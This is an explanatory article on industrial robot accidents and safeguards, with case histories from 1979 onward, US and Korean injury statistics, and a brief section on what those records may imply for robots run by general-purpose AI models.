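# What industrial robot accidents suggest about robots run by general-purpose AI models

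## How robot arms hurt people and how factories guard against it

An industrial robot is a programmable, powered machine, usually an arm, that moves parts or tools in a workplace. Factories use robots to weld, paint, assemble and pack, and to load other machines. Robots have killed and injured workers since 1979, so factories normally keep them behind fences. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from the US workplace safety agency, cites an estimate of more than two million robots in workplaces at the end of 2018. The guide divides a robot system into four parts: the jointed arm, the controller (the computer that drives the motors), the teach pendant (a handheld control unit) and the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper or a welding torch.

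Traditionally, a worker programs an arm by steering it with the pendant from one position to the next and storing each one. The controller then repeats the sequence, and the movement stays the same as long as the parts and surroundings do. But programs are often complex, as OSHA points out. Some movements occur only rarely, and one program can call up another that runs at a different speed. So someone who has watched a robot for a week may not have seen everything it does.

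### A still robot may not be off

*Safety Measures When Operating the Robot*, part of Hyundai Robotics' manual, lists five states in which an arm stands still. In four of them, the motors have power and nobody may enter the robot's work area: a temporary stop, the end of a program run, a wait for a signal from another machine, and any other wait in progress. The drive power is off only in an emergency stop, and even then the company warns workers to be ready for sudden movement.

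A robot arm waiting for a signal is especially dangerous because it looks to a bystander as if its power is off. An arm that unloads a casting machine, for example, holds still until the machine signals that the next part is ready, then starts moving at working speed. In one accident OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the sensor's signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

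### Energy, reach and surprise

When a robot arm strikes or crushes someone, three things are generally true: the arm has enough energy to do harm, the person is within its reach, and the arm moves in a way the person did not expect. OSHA discusses all three but does not group them together.

A moving arm's kinetic energy rises in proportion to the moving mass and to the square of its speed. The danger also depends on what the arm carries and what is behind the person. A slow, light arm can still drive a blade into a hand, and OSHA warns that even robots that lift only three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. An arm does far more harm when it pushes a person against a post than when it pushes them into open space.

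It is easy to underestimate a robot's reach. A program normally uses only part of the space the arm can sweep, so the arm may be able to reach a corner that has been empty all morning. The rear of the robot swings too, and in 1984, in one of the early deaths, it pinned a man to a steel pole.

A robot arm can move unexpectedly when a sensor changes state, a colleague touches the wrong switch, a component fails, or the person using the handheld controller misjudges which way is "left" because the robot hangs upside down. According to OSHA, the most common problem is that people become so familiar with the machine that they put themselves in a dangerous position while programming or repairing it.

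The scheme does not cover every accident. A failing gripper can throw a part at someone far outside the arm's reach, a person with a trapped sleeve may see what is coming, and electric shocks and burst hydraulic hoses injure people in other ways. But removing one of the conditions is usually enough to prevent blows and crushing, and each of the standard safeguards removes or weakens at least one.

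### From the fence to the padlock

A fence keeps people out of the robot arm's reach by enclosing the robot cell, the area in which the robot works. Builders often add mechanical stops that limit how far the arm can swing. A fence has no electronics that could fail, but it protects people only if it closes off every side.

People still have to get in to clear jams, clean, adjust, teach or repair, which safety engineers call non-routine entry. So the fence has a gate with an interlock, a device that stops the robot when the gate opens and keeps it from starting while the gate stays open. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A person has to press a separate reset button first. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers of the main standard for safety controls, explains that the control must detect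 a change in the reset signal, so a button wedged down does not count. Some robots also have a safety plug at the gate, which workers pull out and carry in with them so that nobody outside can switch the robot to automatic mode. All of this depends on a switch that correctly detects whether the gate is open. Epson's *Precautions for Teaching and Programming* calls it "extremely hazardous" to work with the switch taped over.

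Where parts or people pass through often, a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, can replace the gate. The robot stops when something interrupts the beams. The US research institute NIOSH recommended light curtains, motion sensors and floor sensors as a backup to interlocked gates in *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). If an arm needs half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before it does, so the curtain has to stand well clear of the arm. OSHA advises employers to keep checking both the stopping performance and the distances. A curtain detects only what crosses it, so the cell also needs a floor mat or a laser scanner to detect someone already standing beyond the beams.

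None of these devices helps a worker who has to be inside with the power on. This is usually a programmer teaching the robot a new path, who needs to see up close where the tool meets the part. The robot then runs in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres (ten inches) per second. At that speed, an arm that normally moves at two metres per second has one sixty-fourth of its usual kinetic energy, and the person has some time to step aside. The programmer also holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that is usually on the pendant. The arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes harder, since a frightened person may do either. Hyundai Robotics also requires a second person to watch from the operating panel, and one of the two must be ready to press the emergency stop.

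A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a safety device such as an interlock or a light curtain triggers a protective stop without anyone having to notice the danger. In ABB's manual, *What is an emergency stop?* defines it as a state that overrides every other robot control, removes power from the motors and lasts until someone resets it by hand. It is still rather weak protection, because somebody has to see the danger and reach a button before the arm arrives, and a person whom the arm has already pinned may not be able to. Accordingly, the chapter *Robot stopping functions* in another robot manual treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and never as a substitute for them.

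Lockout/tagout removes a machine's energy before anyone goes inside. The worker shuts the machine down, opens the switch that connects it to its power supply, and fastens that switch open with a personal padlock and a name tag. Next the worker releases any energy left in charged capacitors, springs, compressed air or a raised arm, and tries to start the machine to make sure it won't run. Everyone who works inside adds their own lock and removes only that one. Epson's *Designing a Safe Robot System* explains that the purpose is to keep a third party from turning the robot on by accident while someone is inside the barriers. OSHA describes such an accident, in which a fellow worker tripped the power switch during maintenance and the arm struck the maintenance worker's hand.

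US rules require lockout/tagout for most servicing and maintenance. But it takes time, and a technician cannot watch a fault recur while the robot's power is off. For repairs that need the power on, OSHA relies instead on manual mode, which protects workers less than locking the power off.

### How a robot stops

Cutting the power is not always the best way to stop a heavy arm in motion. Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines for the company's own arms.

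In a category 0 stop, the power goes off immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, independently of the others, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest along its path, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors also bring the arm to rest along its path, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in position.

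Universal Robots uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for the protective stop that a guard triggers. Other makers choose differently. ABB, for example, sets its emergency stop to category 0 by default. Category 2 suits production because work resumes quickly and the hardware wears less. But it is another case where a robot stands still with its motors powered, so sensors must keep monitoring the area for people, and a safety function must monitor the arm and stop it immediately if it moves. Under those conditions, OSHA's guidance lets the robot resume by itself, without a restart button, once the area is certain to be clear of people.

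### The safety controller

Factories use a safety controller to stop the robot arm when someone opens a gate. This separate, certified computer can stop the arm whatever the robot's main software commands. *Machine Safety*, a university course text from Norway (Lundteigen, 2026), lists it among the protective devices that are independent of the machine's own control system. The controller receives signals from gate switches, light curtains and emergency stop buttons, and it controls the power to the motors.

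The main reason for keeping the safety program separate is that it is short and should rarely change, while the main software is long and changes with every new product. OSHA counts software errors and electrical interference among the known sources of robot hazards. According to DGUV, the safety program typically does little more than assign inputs to outputs, such as cutting the power if the gate is open. Engineers can test such simple logic thoroughly, and an inspector can check whether anyone has altered the settings since the last visit by comparing a checksum, a short number computed from them.

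A simple safety controller acts on only a few signals, such as a gate position, a speed or a joint angle, so it has no information about whether a movement makes sense. If the arm swings the wrong way at a permitted speed inside its permitted space, it breaks no limit and the controller does nothing.

### Performance levels

Safety controls can fail too. A performance level, from a to e, grades how rarely they may do so. It applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the device that cuts the power. A dangerous failure means that the function has stopped protecting people. Someone can be hurt as a result only if they walk in while it is out of action. The failure ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

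| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 1,140 to 11,400 |

Level d is usual for robots. The years are averages over many machines, and no single gate switch will last a century. If a thousand cells ran day and night, each with one level d function, between one and nine of those functions would fail dangerously in a year.

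The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, required level d for almost all safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes how the 2025 edition replaced this with a list of default levels. Protective stops, enabling devices and the speed limit for manual mode still require level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c, which fits its role as a backup. Designers may use other levels if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots have lower requirements, usually level b.

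A high grade does not cover the risk to a person who climbs over the fence, or a hazard for which nobody specified a safety function. The standard is also written only for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025).

### When a model chooses the movements

These safeguards were developed for robots that replay stored programs. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. A model-driven robot is a robot whose actions a foundation model chooses. A person gives it an instruction, such as to empty a crate, and the model selects the movements, in many designs directly from camera images. Nobody stores the path point by point, so the same instruction can lead to different movements when the crate is elsewhere or the light changes. The motors and their energy may be the same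 as in any other arm, and a conventional safety controller can still cut the power. However, DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard for such controllers contains no specific requirements for AI. New EU machinery rules that do address AI apply from 20 January 2027, according to Lundteigen.

More than four decades of accidents show how robots that repeat stored programs injure people. It is unclear how much of this applies to robots run by general-purpose AI models, which don't repeat a fixed program. Some kinds of accident may recur no matter what chooses the robot's movements, while others may become less common as stored programs are replaced. The new robots may also fail in ways that don't appear in the accident records because earlier robots weren't capable of them.

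## The first deaths and the first safety rules, 1979 to 1989

The first person known to have died in a robot accident was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He was killed on 25 January 1979 by one of the transfer vehicles, each weighing about a ton, that fetched parts from high racks in an automated store. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals ruling in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), Williams had entered the third level of the store to investigate a malfunction when the vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The ruling gives the date as 26 January, but other accounts say the 25th.

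Accounts differ slightly on why Williams was fetching parts by hand. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the automatic retrieval was too slow, so he was getting a part from a bin himself. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, blames a fault in the inventory system, after which someone asked him to fetch parts. Either way, the storage system was not delivering parts properly, and Williams went in while the vehicles were still running. The robot kept working after it hit him, and nobody found him for half an hour, as Layne (2023) notes in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

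Williams's family sued Litton, the manufacturer, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury found Litton negligent and in breach of an implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. The two sides then settled for less, with Litton admitting no fault.

Litton had supplied a lock-out system with the store. The company argued that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out was on, and that Ford had broken both promises. It wanted Ford to repay the cost of the settlement, but the courts refused. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, the Michigan Supreme Court explained that Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages and that the family had sued Litton for Litton's own fault (Levin, 1989). So neither appeal settled whether the lock-out was off because of Ford, and Litton bore the cost.

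### Kenji Urada, 1981

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old repairman at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died on 4 July 1981. He was inspecting and servicing the equipment around a robot after a fault had appeared, according to Fujimori's (藤森) *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a report on Japan's special rules for industrial robots. The robot's arm pressed on his back and ruptured his internal organs.

Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence, so the robot still had power when he reached it. Why the arm moved is less clear. In Posch's account, Urada accidentally switched the robot on while it was in manual mode. Fujimori groups the case with accidents in which a robot suddenly resumes normal operation while a worker is dealing with a fault. In either case, opening the fence would have protected him.

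It might also have saved him after the arm trapped him. According to Posch, investigators found that Urada's colleagues did not know how to work the robot's controls or that opening the fence would turn it off. They had to wait until someone cut the power.

### The die-cast operator, 1984

On 21 July 1984 a robot pinned a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting company in Michigan, and he died five days later. NIOSH sent an epidemiologist and two engineers to the plant in August, and their reports give the fullest account of any early robot death.

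The company had bought the robot second-hand and designed the safeguards itself, without the manufacturer's help, according to *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990). Every minute or so, the robot took a hot casting out of a die-cast machine, dipped it in a tank and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. A rail made of two horizontal pipes, the upper one at waist height, ran around part of the cell and had an interlocked gate. But NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 32-inch (81-centimetre) opening between the gate and the die-cast machine, and a 19-inch opening at the far end of the rail. Anyone could walk in without opening the gate, and the robot would keep running.

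At about one o'clock the operator entered the robot's work area with an air gun, either through an opening or over the rail. Several colleagues believed he was clearing scrap metal off the floor. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, says another employee usually did this job, with the robot on hold. This time the robot was running automatically. Its rear end swung and pinned him against a steel pole, which the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed.

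The robot stalled against his chest but kept pushing, because the controller was still driving it along the programmed path. A worker at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues tried to move the robot with its teach pendant, failed, and had to fetch a second pendant from another robot. By the time they freed the operator, the robot had been pressing on him for about half an hour.

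The coroner found no crush injuries, and X-rays showed no damage to the operator's bones or organs. He died of brain damage because his heart and breathing had stopped. The harm therefore came from lasting pressure rather than a violent blow. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) suggested programming robots to reverse when they meet an obstacle, which one American manufacturer's robots could already do.

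NIOSH concluded that the main factor "may have been the behavior of the victim". He had finished a week-long robot course three weeks earlier, and colleagues had previously seen him inside the running cell and warned him. That verdict is harsh, given that his employer had left an opening about as wide as a door. Sanderson and colleagues themselves accept that neither the victim nor the management had recognised the danger of the pole. Afterwards, the company mostly changed the layout. It put up a six-foot chain-link fence, closed the openings and removed the pole.

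### Why NIOSH called it the first

Sanderson and colleagues describe the 1984 death as the first publicly documented robot fatality in the United States. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a jury had already decided the Williams case, and Ford was asking a court to dismiss Litton's claim a week before the robot pinned the die-cast operator.

CDC more carefully called the 1984 death the first documented case "based on information available to NIOSH". NIOSH had learned of it through a voluntary scheme in which coroners reported deaths involving products, and may never have received a report on Williams. The definition of a robot may also help explain why his death was not counted. Sanderson and colleagues used a trade association's definition, a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator", which fits a programmable arm better than a vehicle in a storage rack. But they do not mention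 Williams, so it is unclear whether they excluded the case or did not know of it. Layne, who works at NIOSH, now counts the 1979 death as the first in the United States and the 1984 death as the first that NIOSH investigated.

### What the deaths had in common

Sanderson and colleagues compared the 1984 case with four deaths in Japan. One victim, probably Urada, was a repairman who climbed a fence. Another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third switched a robot back on before he was completely clear of it, and the fourth was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it. The researchers found five shared features: the victims were experienced and trained, they went in to fix something, they bypassed a safety measure, the robot struck them from behind, and it pushed them against other equipment.

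The researchers thought these similarities might predict future deaths, though they had only five cases. The next death NIOSH investigated had some of the same features. Etherton and Collins report that in October 1986 a robot that moved starter motor housings between milling machines killed a 51-year-old operator with nine years' experience of the cell. The robot was running automatically. He could have entered through either of two unguarded openings, and nobody knows why he went in. The arm pinned him on a conveyor, but it struck him in the chest, so he may well have been facing it.

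The same robot had hit this man on the head ten months earlier. In response, his employer told him again to stop the robot before going in, and added a folding gate. Only half of the gate had an interlock, and the openings remained. After his death, the company closed the openings and set a time limit on each programmed movement, so that a robot stalled against a person would lose power automatically.

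### The first surveys

A handful of deaths is too few to show which tasks are the most dangerous, and the early injury surveys were not much larger. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 injuries, of which 15 (42 per cent) happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 (39 per cent) during normal operation. The popular idea that nearly all early accidents happened during maintenance is therefore exaggerated. Still, robots spend most of their time in production, so an hour of repair or programming was probably much more dangerous than an hour of normal running, though the series doesn't include the working hours needed to check this.

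A Japanese study from 1977 covered 18 cases. Sanderson and colleagues call unauthorised entry an important factor in them, but CDC reports that it accounted for 11.2 per cent, which would be two cases. In Sweden the share was 5.1 per cent. CDC says programming and repair accounted for the largest share of the injuries in both countries. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes the 18 Japanese cases as near accidents, so some of these people may not have been hurt.

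The surveys don't fit well with NIOSH's emphasis on disobedient workers. The men who died had often been where they were not supposed to be, but the injury figures suggest that most injured workers had a legitimate reason to be near the robot. Preventing those injuries would have required a way to make the robot safe to work on, which discipline could not provide.

A nationwide survey by Japan's labour ministry in July 1982, with a sample of 190, found six robot accidents from 1981, including Urada's. In five of them, the arm had touched the worker. Kawaguchi, Suguimoto and colleagues warned in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (1982) that incidents were much more common than accidents, and that people still did many kinds of manual work around robots that were supposed to save labour.

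It was also hard to say how risky a robot was compared with other machines. Helander and Karwan cite a Swedish study that found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one for every 45 robots per year. That made robots about as dangerous as presses, which had one accident for every 50 machines per year. But countries counted robots differently, so one country's accident rate per robot is a poor guide to another's. CDC's estimate of 6,200 American robots in 1982, 22 per cent of the world total, implies about 28,000 worldwide, while Kawaguchi and colleagues counted more than 90,000 in Japan alone. The Japanese figure probably included much simpler machines, since Japan's later legal definition covers arms that can only run through a fixed sequence.

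### Keeping people outside

Japan was the first of the two countries to make rules specifically for robots. According to Fujimori, its safety regulations treated robots like any other machine until Urada's death. In 1983 the ministry added rules on teaching, normal operation, inspection and repair. Employers had to put up a fence or take equivalent measures wherever contact with a running robot could endanger workers. Instead of a fence, the ministry accepted light beams or a guard posted at the cell. It also accepted a rope with a warning sign if the employer made sure workers knew what it meant.

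The rules also covered work inside the fence. Employers had to stop the robot for cleaning, repair and adjustment, but the ministry accepted that some teaching and inspection required a person within reach of a moving arm. For those tasks, it required written procedures and special training. Robots with motors of 80 watts or less were exempt because the ministry considered them unlikely to hurt anyone.

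In the United States, NIOSH issued its alert in December 1984, telling employers that operators should never be within reach of a working robot. It recommended instruments that would let technicians diagnose faults from outside. If someone had to go in, a second person should stand by to turn the robot off. Supervisors had to make sure that the robot was on hold, powered down or running slowly before anyone entered.

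The NIOSH alert allowed putting the robot on "hold" as an alternative to turning off its power before people went in. This was a weak point, because NIOSH's own investigators had recommended teaching workers, "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

The first American robot safety standard, R15.06, appeared in 1986. A 1984 draft by the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body, called for stronger barriers around more dangerous robots. Chains, ropes, railings and lines on the floor counted only as warnings, and a more dangerous robot might need a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate. The final version, which Etherton and Collins quote, required a separate restart after someone closed the gate. It also required that the gate be the only way through an interlocked barrier. The cells in which the two American operators died in 1984 and 1986 had interlocked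 gates but would have failed this requirement because there were openings beside the gates.

Sanderson and colleagues mention a trend in several European countries towards less guarding, on the theory that barriers create a false sense of security and that workers without them learn self-discipline. The 1986 death is evidence against relying on self-discipline, because the operator had nine years' experience and a previous injury from the same robot, and he still went in while it was running.

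R15.06 was a voluntary standard, and many companies did not follow it. A few years later, *Survey of robot safety in industry* covered 19 companies with more than 580 robots and found that only 20 per cent of the robots were completely enclosed. Another 60 per cent had a limited barrier or none. Many sites used light curtains and floor mats, so some robots without fences were still protected, but the survey also found poor compliance with both the standard and OSHA's regulations.

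### Making it safe to be inside

The 1984 draft of R15.06 required every robot capable of dangerous movement to have a slow speed for use when programmers and others had to work beside a powered arm. Sanderson and colleagues point out that no experiment had yet established what speed was slow enough for a person to notice an unexpected movement and get away. They called for research, and in 1987 Helander and Karwan submitted to NIOSH a study of people's reactions. By 1990, Etherton and Collins were recommending that robots move no faster than 25 centimetres per second near people, which is still the limit in manual mode.

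OSHA published guidelines on robot safety in 1987. Layne notes that the agency cited the Japanese and Swedish surveys, which found that many injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, set-up and programming. OSHA accordingly warns that an unintended movement could injure operators, programmers and repair workers while they are within the robot's reach, so employers also had to plan for people inside the fence.

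The lockout/tagout rule, which OSHA issued in 1989, protected repair workers by requiring employers to cut all power to the machine. It covers the servicing of machines in general and was not written for robots. NIOSH had published guidelines in 1983 on controlling hazardous energy during maintenance, before it investigated its first robot death. OSHA's rule requires an employer to assume that someone will be inside the machine and that a colleague may try to start it.

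The store where Williams died already had a lock-out system, but according to Litton, whether anyone used it depended on what Ford had promised its supplier. By the time the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim on 28 December 1989, OSHA had issued the rule that required employers to lock off machines during servicing.

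## What the fatality and severe-injury records show, 1992 to 2022

The early surveys covered a few dozen injuries at most. A fuller record begins in 1992, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics started a national census of fatal injuries at work. Its staff combine death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files, and usually require two documents to confirm that a death was work-related. The census also includes the self-employed and workers on small farms, whom the bureau's main injury survey leaves out. For each death, a coder writes a short account and picks codes for the object involved and the type of event.

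Because none of the codes stood for a robot, Layne searched the written accounts from 1992 to 2017 for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton", then read every hit. A death counted if, for example, a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine that killed them, or someone fell from a height while servicing a robot. It did not count if the account merely mentioned robots as part of the person's usual job. The search found 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year.

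### How the 41 people died

Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83 per cent) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78 per cent), the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. The census coders classed 25 victims as caught in or compressed by running machinery and five as struck by an object. Most of these people therefore probably died squeezed between the robot and something else, as the die-cast operator did in 1984.

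Thirty-two of the deaths happened in manufacturing, including 12 at makers of vehicles and other transport equipment and six at makers of plastic and rubber goods. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each. At least 29 of the victims worked for employers with more than 100 staff, probably because larger companies could more easily afford robots, not because they used them less carefully.

Layne could identify the kind of robot in 30 cases. Robots that served die-casting and injection-moulding machines were involved in the most deaths, with six, followed by welding robots and forklifts with four each and press robots with three. Robots that unload die-casting and moulding machines stand still between cycles with their motors powered. This may have contributed to some of the six deaths, but the census data aren't detailed enough to tell.

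In 24 of the 41 cases (59 per cent), someone was maintaining the robot. The accounts described the job in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs are often short and may hold up production, which gives people a reason to skip the lockout.

The count of 24 maintenance deaths is a minimum, because an account could leave maintenance out. Accounts could also leave out safeguards, so although only ten mentioned a robot cell, cage or light curtain, the other 31 robots may have had one too. The event codes would have been a poor substitute for reading the accounts. Coders marked only 11 of the workers as caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning, although some of the other 13 maintenance deaths may have been falls or collisions, which have their own codes.

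### Did maintenance deaths increase?

Maintenance seems to have become a much more common setting for robot deaths over time. Layne compared the first 13 years with the last 13:

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Account mentions maintenance | 8 (42%) | 16 (73%) |
| Account names the type of robot | 10 (53%) | 20 (91%) |

The last row suggests that the written accounts became more detailed, which is a simpler explanation than a change in how people died. The number of accounts that mention maintenance and the number that name the type of robot both doubled. Every robot has a type, so the second increase can only come from more detailed accounts, which would also mention maintenance more often. In 2011, the census greatly expanded the space for the written account. Layne gives this as one possible reason for both increases, along with better data collection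 and more attention to robots from safety professionals.

A few omissions could account for the whole difference. Eleven of the early accounts contain no mention of maintenance, and if six of those deaths in fact happened during maintenance, the two halves match. Nine early accounts lack even the type of robot, so six omissions are easy to believe. The difference could also be partly chance. If the true share was the same in both halves, the probability of a gap at least this large is about 6 per cent by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables.

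Still, reporting may not explain all of the apparent increase in maintenance's share of deaths. The longer accounts began six years into the second half, so comparing the years before and after 2011 would have been a better test. A real shift is also plausible, because better fencing prevents deaths during normal operation but does less to protect people whose jobs take them inside it. The data support the claim that maintenance featured in most robot deaths over the whole period, but they are too weak to show that its share increased.

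### Why NIOSH once counted 61 deaths

NIOSH (2017) gave a higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 when it announced a new research centre for workplace robots. Layne's count covers two more years but has 20 fewer deaths. Like Layne's count, the figure of 61 came from keyword searches of the fatality census, according to *OSHA in the age of robotics*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN.

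NIOSH's announcement does not describe the method, and Layne does not discuss the earlier figure. The most likely explanation is that Layne rejected more of the search results. A keyword search turns up many cases in which no robot hurt anyone. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot", for example, include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) reviewed the claims their keywords had found and kept only 45 per cent. The earlier researchers may also have used different keywords or a broader definition of a robot.

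If the difference does come from the review, about a third of the deaths in the earlier count depended on one reader's judgement of a short account. The count of 41 is not necessarily better in every respect, since Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths.

### A flat count and many more robots

In 2017 NIOSH expected deaths to increase, because companies were buying more industrial robots and starting to use collaborative robots, powered exoskeletons and autonomous vehicles. Layne's figures show no clear increase up to that year.

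| Years | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 1998–2002 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2008–2012 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2013–2017 | 9 | 1.8 |

The first period is a year longer than the others. Differences this small can easily be due to chance, but with so few cases, a real trend could also be missed. The totals for the two halves, 19 and 22, are statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a doubling.

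The number of robots grew much faster than the number of deaths. Companies worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017. For the United States, NIOSH cites a count of more than 310,000 factory robots from the 2021 yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. With that many robots, 1.8 deaths a year is about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 robots per year. American factories had fewer robots in 2013–2017, so the true rate was somewhat higher. If they had 200,000, it was 0.9. The deaths also include some that involved forklifts and other mobile machines, which the yearbook's count of industrial robots probably leaves out.

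Deaths per robot almost certainly fell, and that trend matters more than the exact rate. Deaths per year rose by about half between the first period and the last, but the number of American robots almost certainly grew far more. Even if it only tripled, deaths per robot would have fallen by about half.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that entering a robot cell became safer. People may spend less time within reach of each robot, which the census does not record, perhaps because newer robots jam less often and one technician looks after more of them.

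Robots compare less well with other machines, because the number of robot deaths did not fall noticeably. Marsh and Fosbroke (2015), in *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010*, used the same census and found that deaths per hour worked from machines of all kinds fell by 2.8 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. Tractors and forklifts account for almost 40 per cent of those deaths, so stationary machines make a fairer comparison for robot arms. For stationary machines, the rate fell by 3.5 per cent a year and the number of deaths fell by 56 per cent overall. In manufacturing, the rate for stationary machines fell by 5.8 per cent a year from 2003 to 2010.

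However, the number of robots was growing while fewer people were probably operating many other machines. Marsh and Fosbroke suggest that deaths from stationary machines fell partly because work shifted from manufacturing to services, and partly because engineers made the machines safer. Deaths from robots held steady while the number of robots grew rapidly, so robots may have become safer as fast as presses and lathes did, or faster. Determining whether they did would require knowing how many presses and lathes were in use and how many people worked on them.

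Robots accounted for a tiny share of machine deaths. Marsh and Fosbroke counted 14,625 machine deaths from 1992 to 2010, and judging by Layne's figures, roughly one in 500 involved a robot. In manufacturing, stationary machines killed 494 people from 2003 to 2010, and robots can account for at most about three per cent of those deaths.

### Severe injuries

Deaths are too rare to show how robots usually hurt people. Since 2015, US employers have had to report to OSHA any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022, just under ten a year.

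Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly leg and foot fractures, as one would expect when low vehicles bump into people or run over their feet.

The amputations show, as the fatality records could not, that even a light arm or a gripper can cause a severe injury, because cutting off a finger takes much less energy than crushing a chest. A worker can also be injured with only a hand in the wrong place, and a sensor that reliably detects a standing person may miss a hand. Sanders, Şener and Chen therefore call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. Where contact still happens, they want designers to concentrate on reducing the harm to fingers.

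Mobile robots accounted for 30 per cent of these accidents but only 17 per cent of the deaths Layne counted. Perhaps they are more likely to injure people than to kill them. But the injury reports are more recent, so companies may have had more mobile robots by then.

Ten severe accidents a year is surely too low a figure for the whole country. The reports come only from states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, which excludes Michigan, one of the two states with the most robot deaths. They also exclude injuries that involved neither a hospital admission nor an amputation. By comparison, Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio alone over 20 years, most of them for minor injuries.

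### South Korea's larger series

Researchers have rarely studied robot accidents in other countries. Suresh and colleagues list seven studies of robot deaths and injuries since 1987, from the United States, Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland. The most useful foreign figures come from South Korea. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents found in government statistics and investigation reports for 2009 to 2019.

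A robot caught or crushed someone in 191 of these accidents (52 per cent) and hit someone in 134 (36 per cent). Thirteen people fell, and parts or tools that came loose from a robot hit 12. As in the American injury reports, hands and fingers were injured most often (31 per cent), followed by the head and face (24 per cent) and the neck, shoulders and chest (22 per cent).

Non-routine entry accounts for well over 43 per cent of the Korean accidents, and perhaps for a large majority. Maintenance accounts for 43 per cent, operation for 46 per cent, and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. However, Lee and colleagues report that the accidents in operation involved abnormal jobs, typically removing debris without properly stopping the robot, checking the products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly starts. Layne would count clearing a jam as maintenance, so the Korean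 figure may understate maintenance relative to Layne's data.

Accidents with other machines show a similar concentration. Across Korean manufacturing, about 54 per cent of accidents in which a machine trapped someone happened during repair, maintenance, cleaning and similar tasks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures*. ("Kkiim" is Korean for getting caught in a machine.) So at least part of the pattern in the robot records comes from the much older problem of people having to reach into powerful machines that can start.

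Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour and argue that companies should consider workers' psychology when they assess risks. Their categories make this conclusion rather easy to reach, because they count a colleague operating the robot at random as "unsafe behaviour", even though a padlock on the power switch would prevent this regardless of the colleague's state of mind. Asia Business Daily reports that missing protective equipment was the biggest cause of fatal accidents with machines in general.

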